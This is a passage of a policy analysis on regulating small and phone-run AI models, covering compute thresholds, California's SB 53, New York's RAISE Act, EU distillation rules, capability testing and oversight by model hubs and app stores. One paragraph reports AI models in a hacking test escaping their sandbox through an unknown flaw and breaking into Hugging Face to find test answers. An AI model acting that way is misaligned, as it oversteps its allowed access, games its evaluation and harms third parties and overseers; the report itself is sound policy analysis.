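Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that training methods developed since would let Anthropic build an equally good model with about 10^26. He is an outsider working from published charts, and he has just lowered his earlier estimates for other Claude models. But if he is right, a company could soon build a model as good as Fable 5.0 without crossing the American threshold.

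#### What SB 53 would still cover

SB 53 defines the developer and the model separately. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10^26 operations. If Mythos or Fable exceeded that threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a "large" one with extra duties.

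That doesn't bring Anthropic's other models under the law, because the main duties concern frontier models. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) says that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments. *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their "frontier models", and to publish a safety framework for those models.

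A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be the best in the world at some dangerous task, and California would not require a transparency report for it. Anthropic could still publish one voluntarily. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a frontier model, so they have the same gap.

The one exception is if Anthropic made the model by further training one that had already crossed the threshold. The earlier operations would then count, and the new model would be covered. The larger model's operations probably wouldn't count if the new model had only learned from its output.

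Under SB 53, a company that never starts a training run above 10^26 FLOP isn't a frontier developer, however capable its models are and however much it earns. The law gives no official the power to designate such a company or its models. The European Commission can designate models, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so it isn't public which Claude models exceed the EU threshold, but the Commission's power to designate is meant for models that advance the frontier.

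California has an early chance to respond. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, according to the state register entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists some of the criteria it must weigh. Where possible, the definitions should let people determine early and simply whether a model is covered, and let outsiders verify the answer. Compute meets the first two criteria better than capability tests do, but it does less well on outside verification, since outsiders evidently overestimated Anthropic's compute for months.

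The legislature may not be the only body to act. In September, Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that the governor had told state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

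### What running offline changes

The third premise, that offline models aren't subject to the controls on hosted ones, is true. But providers do much of what size thresholds require before the weights reach anyone's phone. In the EU, a provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate the model and assess its risks, and can do both before releasing the weights.

The EU's other duties fit open-weight models badly. A provider must report serious incidents, but it may never hear of one that happens on an offline phone. It must also protect the model against theft, which has little purpose once it has published the weights.

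This problem comes from how a developer releases a model, not from its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a phone, but when a company downloads it and runs it on its own servers, the developer can't see how the company uses it either.

Hosting a model doesn't guarantee control either. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

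OpenAI may not have been legally required to report any of this. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state didn't consider the breach serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) traces the difficulty to the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED reads the law as excluding safety tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena think that exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI hadn't designed the test to provoke a break-in at another company. A lower size threshold would have made no difference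 on either reading.

Offline use does make it more serious when a threshold misses a dangerous model, because regulators can't recall a popular open-weight model after learning that it is dangerous.

### Lowering the cutoff

A compute threshold would have to be very low to cover phone-sized models. Training a 4B model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Fewer than half of them met its criteria for a notable model, such as being widely used, highly cited or the best at something.

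Even the existing thresholds will soon cover many models. Epoch AI projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP from trends in spending, chip prices and the number of model releases. It also ran a low scenario, in which investment levels off, and a high one, in which the largest computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Low scenario | Current trends | High scenario |
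|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants as one, so an authority that treated each variant as a new model would have more work.

These projections are a reason to raise the thresholds, while Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to lower them. Both reasons can hold, because some developers get much more capability than others from the same compute. By 2030, a threshold of 10^26 operations could catch hundreds of models, many of them far behind the frontier, and still miss a very efficient developer's best one. Kaplan's figures also cast some doubt on the projections. Few companies publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate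 much of it, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies, fewer models will cross the thresholds than these studies predict.

A threshold tied to the frontier, as Erben and colleagues suggested, would keep the number of covered models manageable. Epoch AI also tracks how many notable models each year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Historically the median was 3, and on current trends it would be 11 in 2030. But phone-sized models would fall further below such a threshold every year.

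The best objection to the fourth premise is that the burden depends on what the threshold triggers. The EU's cutoff of 10^23 FLOP is workable because crossing it brings mostly paperwork. Covering hundreds of harmless models is tolerable if each developer only has to summarize its training data, but it would be wasteful if each had to pay experts to attack the model and look for weaknesses. The premise therefore holds only when the duties are heavy.

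### What a compute threshold can still do

The argument succeeds against parameter thresholds, which would select old, weak models ahead of newer, better ones. It is weaker against compute thresholds, because size can be a useful filter without measuring danger, the loss of control offline affects open models of every size, and a low cutoff imposes little burden when the duties are light. The second premise is the strongest part of the argument, though the best evidence for it comes from Claude models in data centres rather than from models on phones.

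Compute therefore can't be the only trigger for regulation, even at the frontier. A law that relies on compute alone, as the American state laws do when they define a frontier model, will miss capable models from efficient developers. The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models below it is sounder in principle, provided the Commission has the staff to look for capable models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

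A compute threshold can still give regulators notice of the largest training runs before they begin, which no test of a finished model can do. It also puts the cost of the first thorough tests on companies that can afford them. If those tests reveal a new dangerous ability, the authorities may have a year or more before a model with that ability fits on a phone. But harmless and dangerous phone-sized models could both fall below the threshold, so regulators need another way to tell them apart.

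## Attaching duties to the developer, the model's ancestry or its tested capabilities

Before a model's release, a law can impose duties based on the company that made it, the older models its developer built on, or the abilities it shows in tests, rather than on its size. Each of these triggers would cover some models that a compute threshold misses, but none easily covers a small company that puts a strong derived model on phones.

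### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. Their illustrative trigger is spending more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

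They argue partly that compute thresholds were already missing strong models in 2024. Shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would still have covered o1-mini, just as one that applied to Anthropic would cover a Claude model just below California's threshold.

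They also think "a model" is a poor legal unit. Developers fine-tune and combine their models all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define when a changed model counts as new. A law aimed at the company could require it to regularly disclose any major new ability in anything it is training, storing or offering. Nobody would then have to decide whether a compressed phone version is a separate model.

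Other risks don't come from any single model, such as a company failing to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies or hiring a saboteur. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as firms because their products change quickly and one bad internal process can make a safe product risky overnight. Product-by-product approval suits drugs better because they change slowly, and a manufacturer's later actions don't usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous.

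An open-weight model on a phone is closer to the drug. Once people have downloaded it, what the developer does later has little effect on how dangerous that copy is. For these models, the comparison with banks supports regulating the company's work up to the release, but little of what it does afterward.

#### Revenue tests

California's SB 53 applies a compute threshold to models and a revenue threshold to companies. Most of its obligations fall only on frontier developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The revenue threshold only narrows the group selected by the compute threshold, so it doesn't bring in a rich company that has never trained a model that large.

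The $500 million includes the revenue of affiliates, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A large company therefore can't avoid the test by training its models in a small subsidiary.

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) propose regulating developers based on their revenue instead of compute and training cost. They write for a16z, a venture capital firm whose AI start-ups could gain from an exemption for low-revenue companies. They argue that a company with high revenue can pay for lawyers and audits, whereas one that spends heavily on training may have no money left for them.

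Appenzeller and Perault's better argument is that nobody can say what a derived model cost. DeepSeek made one by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 70B on about a million examples of step-by-step reasoning from another DeepSeek model. They put the cost of that final run at under $1,000, or closer to $1 billion if they include all the research and development that Meta and DeepSeek did on the models involved. Revenue is much easier to establish than the cost of such a model.

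But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with what its models can do. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test once it spent half the money on research, but no revenue test would cover it. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from a model that runs on millions of phones. It also matters where the cutoff is set. Appenzeller and Perault think a $5 million cutoff proposed in Colorado would catch too many start-ups, and they view a Texas proposal of $100 billion, 200 times California's figure, more favorably.

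#### The small firm with a strong model

A threshold based on a developer's spending or revenue would miss a small firm that starts from someone else's model. PrismML didn't need to train a 27-billion-parameter model to put one on a phone, because Alibaba had already trained it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. A second law could cover the firms behind the frontier while there are few of them, though Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small. Strict rules on who may possess or use a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They favour spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, and admit that they don't have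 "any very good answer" to the rest of the problem.

### Counting compute through a chain of models

A rule based on ancestry would add the computing used to make one model to the totals of models derived from it, whoever owns them. Which models the rule covers depends heavily on what computing it counts.

Take a phone model with 4 billion parameters whose developer distils it from a teacher with 200 billion. The teacher's training text was 20 trillion tokens long. The phone model trains on 10 trillion, including 2 trillion that the teacher wrote. The developer had the teacher write 4 trillion and threw away the worse half. The usual formulas give three amounts:

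- Training the teacher took 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Writing the 4 trillion tokens took 2 × 200 billion × 4 trillion, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the phone model took 6 × 4 billion × 10 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The teacher is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The phone model's own training took a hundredth as much computing as the teacher's.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count almost everything the developer did to produce the model, including training a teacher model and the versions it tried and abandoned. They fear that developers will otherwise move their computing into activities the rule leaves out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek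 distilled some of V3's abilities. This method brings the phone model's total to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold.

They would not count the computing behind open models and data that a developer gets free from someone else, because records of how much computing went into open models are often poor and anyone can start from the same files. If the teacher were another company's open-weight model, the total would drop to 1.8 × 10^24. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then continuing from it without counting the earlier computing, they suggest still counting anything the same developer released openly in, for instance, the previous six months.

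Under the European Commission's guidelines, less computing counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider must include the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even data it discarded, but may leave out the training of a teacher model used in distillation. The phone model's total is then 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, whoever owns the teacher. If the teacher's text is publicly accessible, the provider needn't count the computing used to generate it either, and the total falls to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

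The rule on discarded data can matter more than the size of the phone model. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. At that rate, the teacher would have to generate 20 trillion tokens to yield the same 2 trillion, and the total would reach 8.2 × 10^24, just short of the threshold.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest adjusting for the compute a developer saves by reusing a model, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. Multiplying the phone model's own training compute by ten gives 2.4 × 10^24.

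| Counting rule | Phone model's total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.4 × 10^23 | No |
| European Commission, teacher's text public | 2.4 × 10^23 | No |
| European Commission, teacher's text private | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, with the full tenfold adjustment | 2.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Casper and colleagues, another company's open teacher | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
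| Casper and colleagues, developer's own teacher | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Only the fullest count puts the phone model over the threshold, and it would do the same to any other student of that teacher. Even a spelling corrector with 100 million parameters would start at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Full counting closes the loophole but does almost nothing to identify which students are capable.

It also depends on what developers disclose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect when a company uses distillation to stay below a threshold. Appenzeller and Perault ask how a small developer would get reliable figures from the companies whose models it built on. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates if the developer itemises them in a report that a regulator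 can audit.

A developer that distilled a model without permission from the teacher's owner has a further reason not to disclose the teacher. A House committee has unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against such extraction. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, supports the bill's aim but considers its definition of extraction too broad because it relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. The bill targets theft, so it wouldn't require safety tests of a student model distilled with permission.

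### New York's clause on distilled models

New York came closest to including a model's ancestry in an American frontier AI law. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if its own computing cost exceeded $5 million.

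The clause would have missed the phone model in the example because its teacher is below 10^26. Even with a larger teacher, the phone model would have cost too little to train. The act counted only the cost of the final training run, at average American cloud prices. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, that run would cost about $400,000. On the same assumptions, a student with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 18 trillion tokens to reach $5 million.

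The definition of distillation was narrow as well. The smaller model had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a developer could have argued that a much weaker model didn't count. The larger model also had to be above the compute threshold, so a model distilled from another distilled model below the threshold wasn't covered.

The clause also would not have covered a start-up. The act put its duties on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a "frontier model" under the act but would have had no duties. The clause mattered mainly for large companies that distilled their own models.

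Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as nearly a word-for-word copy of California's, which had no such clause.

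The replacement text, from the New York State Senate (2026), counts later changes to "a preceding foundation model", so it takes ancestry into account when a developer builds on existing weights. Like California's law, it doesn't clearly do so when a new model is trained on an older model's output. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Under the new definition, the phone model's total is 2.4 × 10^23, about 1/400 of the threshold.

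### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly. The company's duties normally cover only the modification, such as the new training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, though, the Commission presumes that the new version is one too, and the company has the full set of duties.

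Compressing a model takes far less compute than this one-third threshold. If another company quantized the 200-billion-parameter teacher and trained it on 100 billion more tokens to repair the rounding errors, the training would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or half a percent of the teacher's original training compute. The company would need to train on nearly 7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

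A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute faces a different limit, which can be much stricter. For a model without systemic risk, that limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP. A company modifying a 27-billion-parameter model would cross it after about 206 billion tokens of further training. If the company could show that the original was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its limit would be 12 trillion.

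The one-third rule doesn't fit distillation well. Training the phone model took 1% as much computing as training the teacher, or 8% if generating the teacher's text is included, both well below a third. But a student trained from scratch is a new network, so its developer is probably a provider itself. The phone model's 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP is above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23, so the light duties apply.

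If the teacher's own developer distilled the phone model, it is arguable whether the guidelines treat the two as one model. They list distillation and quantization among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, and they treat anything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, the teacher's systemic-risk duties would also cover the phone model. But the guidelines also say that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and this student had one of its own. A quantized copy, by contrast, clearly remains the same model.

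The amount of compute used is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. The $1,000 that DeepSeek's fine-tuning run reportedly cost would buy about 6 × 10^20 FLOP at the chip price above. If Meta trained Llama 70B on as many tokens as its 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute would be more than 3,000 times that. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It calls the one-third figure indicative, so a drastic change made with far less compute could in principle still meet the test.

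### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger would apply to a model because of what it can do, regardless of who made it or how little computing that took. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a threshold based on how well a model finds software flaws in tests, which could identify models that enable cyberattacks.

Such a test is useful for a phone model only before the developer uploads the weights or ships them in an app. The developer could start with cheap automatic tests of a few dangerous skills. If the scores were low, the developer could release the model without further duties. After a high score, specialists would run longer tests, and the developer would have to keep the weights private until they finished.

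Testing requirements can't apply only to models already known to be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. To avoid this, the law would have to require a first round of tests for every model above some easily checked line. That brings back a compute threshold, but only to decide which models get the first tests. The EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover most models that run on phones, but so many of these are harmless that the first round would have to cost almost nothing.

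#### Who would run the tests

The amended RAISE Act already requires large developers to define the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to assess their models against those levels. But each company sets its own levels, and the duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself. It expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first because the field is young. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree.

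Small firms would need help with testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that start-ups that can't manage even a basic audit might abandon a product. A public body could supply the first round of tests and run the longer ones itself. It would also have to keep some test questions secret, or developers could train their models to do badly on them.

Maldonado proposes that a federal body decide what the tests should look for. Congress would tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to catastrophic risks. The center would consult industry and update the definition regularly.

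Such a definition could move with the frontier or stay at a fixed level of danger, and the choice affects whether it covers phone models. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A phone model in 2028 that could hack as well as the best model of 2026 would be two years behind and therefore exempt, although it could do everything that had worried regulators in 2026. Maldonado wants to keep the category to a relatively small number of models, which suggests a moving threshold. To cover phone models, the center would need a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, and would raise it only when defences had improved enough to make that ability less harmful.

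#### Whether the compressed version needs its own test

Quantization usually removes ability, so a test of the original model gives a rough upper limit for the phone version. If the original is harmless, there is little need to test every compressed copy for dangerous skills. If it is dangerous, the company that compressed it should be able to rerun the relevant test to show that the dangerous skill is gone. An average score wouldn't be enough, because compression can affect skills unequally. It weakened Bonsai's tool use much more than its mathematics.

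A model can keep an ability but lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Center for Data Innovation warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier model's abilities without its safety guardrails. A phone version therefore needs its own test of refusals even if its parent model has passed one. A distilled model also needs its own capability test, since its developer may have added training data that wasn't used for the teacher model.

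Testers shouldn't assume that the model will stay on a phone. Models like o1-mini do better when they have more time to think, and anyone can run an open-weight phone model on a server much faster than a phone could. The original RAISE Act partly addressed this by requiring large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. The amended act's list of what a developer's safety framework must cover doesn't include those tests.

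#### What further training can bring out

A test measures the model as the developer presents it, but a user with the weights can train it further. Pre-training gives a model many abilities that it doesn't readily use, and fine-tuning on the right examples can make it use them. Pistillo and Villalobos show that fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute can produce large gains on some tests, particularly narrow ones, as it did for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on mathematics. They find that fine-tuning does much less for general ability. A model could therefore do badly on a hacking test at release and much better after someone had trained it on working attacks.

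That training needn't cost much. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter phone model on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $40 at the price above. The main obstacle is finding or writing good examples.

An evaluator can do the same thing first, by fine-tuning a copy of the model on relevant material and then testing the copy. This gives a better idea of what a determined user could get out of the model, but it can't rule out that someone will later find better data or a better method.

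### Three phone models under the three triggers

PrismML would owe little or nothing for Bonsai 27B under the first two triggers. It is a start-up and very unlikely to spend $1 billion a year on research. Its model card names Qwen3.6 27B as the parent, so the ancestry isn't in doubt. But the conversion probably took well under a third of the original compute, and Casper and colleagues would exempt the original's training because PrismML got the model for free. If Alibaba offers Qwen3.6 27B in the EU, it would owe at least the EU's light duties. Alibaba might also meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, but American regulators would find a Chinese company hard to reach.

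Apple is large enough to meet any of the proposed company tests except perhaps the one on AI spending, which depends on how much of its research counts as AI. SB 53 would cover Apple only if Apple has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its description of its models doesn't give their training compute. If Apple offers AFM 3 Core Advanced in the EU, it would have at least the light duties there for that model.

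The ancestry of Apple's model is harder to establish than Bonsai's. Apple describes a collaboration with Google but doesn't name the Gemini models that apparently served as teachers. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so they would probably count the Gemini teachers' training. If that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, their rule would put Apple's phone model above the EU threshold. The Commission's rule wouldn't count the teachers' training.

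For the distilled 4-billion-parameter model, much depends on who made it. The table assumes a start-up that used another company's open-weight teacher.

| Trigger | Bonsai 27B | Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced | Distilled 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in AI spending (proposal) | Possibly Alibaba, for the original | Probably Apple | Nobody |
| SB 53 | Nobody, as far as is known | Apple, only for models above 10^26 operations | Nobody |
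| EU rules on compute and modification | Alibaba, light duties for the original | Apple, at least light duties | The start-up, light duties |
| Casper and colleagues' count, with a 10^25 threshold | Nobody | Apple, if the Gemini teacher took more than 10^25 FLOP | Nobody |
| Capability test (proposal) | PrismML, if the model reaches the dangerous level | Apple, on the same condition | The start-up, on the same condition |

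If the teacher model's developer had also made the distilled model, its training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP by Casper and colleagues' count, and the EU might treat it as part of the teacher model.

Today all three models would probably score below any level set for catastrophic harm, though the published tests aren't enough to confirm this. PrismML's benchmarks cover only general skills, and Apple's published scores mostly reflect which answers and voices people preferred. Of the triggers discussed here, only a capability trigger could put a substantial duty on PrismML itself, and that duty would have to apply before the company uploaded the file.

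## Oversight through model hubs, app stores and phone makers

Testing can block a model only before its developer releases it. After that, the model reaches people's phones through hubs (websites that host models), app stores or phone manufacturers. A law could require any of these companies to check a model before distributing it, regardless of its size or developer. Because there are few of these companies and most people get their software through them, such a law could greatly reduce the number of people who have a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop a skilled person determined to get one.

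### Five routes to a phone

A phone maker can install a model along with the operating system, as Apple does with AFM 3 Core Advanced. Apple has the weights and the training records, and it can test the model, withhold it from one country or replace it in an update. The business publication Verdict expects phone makers to need this kind of control, because they will have to vary AI features, logging and model updates by region as European, American and Chinese rules diverge.

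When a developer packs a model inside an app, the app store receives the model's weights, and its reviewers can try the app before approving it. They see the developer's claims and how the app behaves in a short trial. They can't tell from the model's billions of parameters what else it can do, so they would have to run tests to find hidden capabilities.

Many apps instead download the model after installation. Almog (2026), in *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill*, advises developers to do this because even a model with half a billion parameters takes up about 400 MB. The programming tool Almog describes can run any chat model saved in a common file format, without special configuration. A developer could therefore get an app approved with one model and later replace it on the download server with one the store's reviewers never saw.

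Some apps also let users choose their own model and load it from a hub. The hub has a description of the model and records of who uploaded it and how often people download it. It also holds the weights, so it could test them. But if someone copies the file from a friend's laptop, no company has a chance to check it.

| Route | Who could check | What they can see | What they could refuse to do |
|---|---|---|---|
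| Installed with the operating system | Phone maker | Weights, test results, often training records | Ship the model, in one country or everywhere |
| Packed inside an app | App store | Weights, the app's description, its behaviour in a trial | List the app |
| Fetched by the app later | App store and the file's host | The store sees the app; the host sees the file | List apps that fetch undeclared models; serve the file |
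| Loaded by the user from a hub | Hub | Weights, description, uploader, downloads | Host the model, recommend it or offer it without conditions |
| Copied from another device | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face is the main hub for open-weight models outside China. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026).

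Hugging Face already has the right to refuse a model. Its terms let it remove any content at its sole discretion and without prior notice, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service. Its content policy also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code.

When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, gating it or disabling access. Gating makes people log in and accept conditions, or wait for the uploader's approval, before they can download the files. Anyone can report a model. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. The company also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

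This system depends on someone noticing a problem, and the ban on hacking models depends on what a model was designed for. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company enforced this ban unevenly. In July the hub held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks but left up similar models, including some from the same uploader, and didn't explain why.

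A purpose test also does little to restrict a capable model with a neutral description. The original GLM-5.3 can build working cyberattacks, but its developer released it as a general model. GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, has the same difficulty because it bans projects designed for making sexual deepfakes and judges projects partly by how their developers configure and market them.

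Hugging Face could test what its models can do, at least crudely. Running each of its 3 million models for one hour on an H100 chip at $3 an hour would cost about $9 million, less than a thousandth of what Nvidia agreed to pay for the company. The largest models would cost more because they need several chips. An hour of automated questions would miss a great deal, but it could identify some models for specialists to examine.

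### What happened to models after their removal

The best-documented mass removal came in May 2025, when pressure from payment processors led the model-sharing site Civitai to ban image models that recreate the likeness of real people. Users had often made pornography with these models, and Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised to save copies and later uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

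They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face wouldn't find them. To find the copies, people had to know about a separate index that linked the original names to the new pages.

Those 5,000 copies are at most a tenth of the models Civitai deleted, but the real share could be higher because the journalist counted only copies that the index could find, and users were still uploading more. Nobody measured how many people used the models before and after the ban. The ban failed to destroy the models, though it made many of them harder for a casual user to find. The index also accepted file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, which Hugging Face could have used to find the same copies.

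Hugging Face has also hosted models that violate its content policy, which bans sexual content created without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of them undressed a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% of the tools in the group's audit had any moderation. These tools run in Hugging Face's cloud service, where the company has far more control than it has over a downloaded file, so it could have done more without new technology.

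According to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026), the findings led France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, to refer the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the French police's reporting service for illegal content.

### Apple's and Google's stores

Google's and Apple's app stores both have rules that apply to generative AI. Google Play makes developers responsible for preventing their apps from generating prohibited content, and requires apps to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Apple's review guidelines make developers responsible for chatbots that their apps offer but that aren't included in the app package, and require filters and a reporting button. Neither company's rules depend on the size of the model. If a model runs offline, user reports may be the only way the developer learns of a problem,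 and the phone can't send them until it reconnects.

"Nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, have tested how well the stores enforce their rules. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that Apple told CNBC within about a week that it had removed 28. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* puts the number at 24 and says Google suspended "several".

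Three months later, the same group found that searches for words like "nudify" and "undress" still led to such apps and that both companies ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Apple removed another 15 apps and Google another seven. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that 31 of the apps the group identified had age ratings that made them available to minors. In May, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take Apple and Google to court, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined them.

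The stores can remove dozens of apps within days of a complaint. They are worse at finding those apps on their own, even when a one-word search is enough. Reviewers would have much less to notice in a general chat app that downloads a capable model after installation. The stores may also hesitate to remove a powerful company's product. Apple threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualised deepfakes but didn't.

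### Laws that already put duties on stores

China goes furthest in making stores check AI apps. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. That month, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store because they lacked the required licences. Since September 2025, app stores in China have had to ask each developer whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check how the app labels that content.

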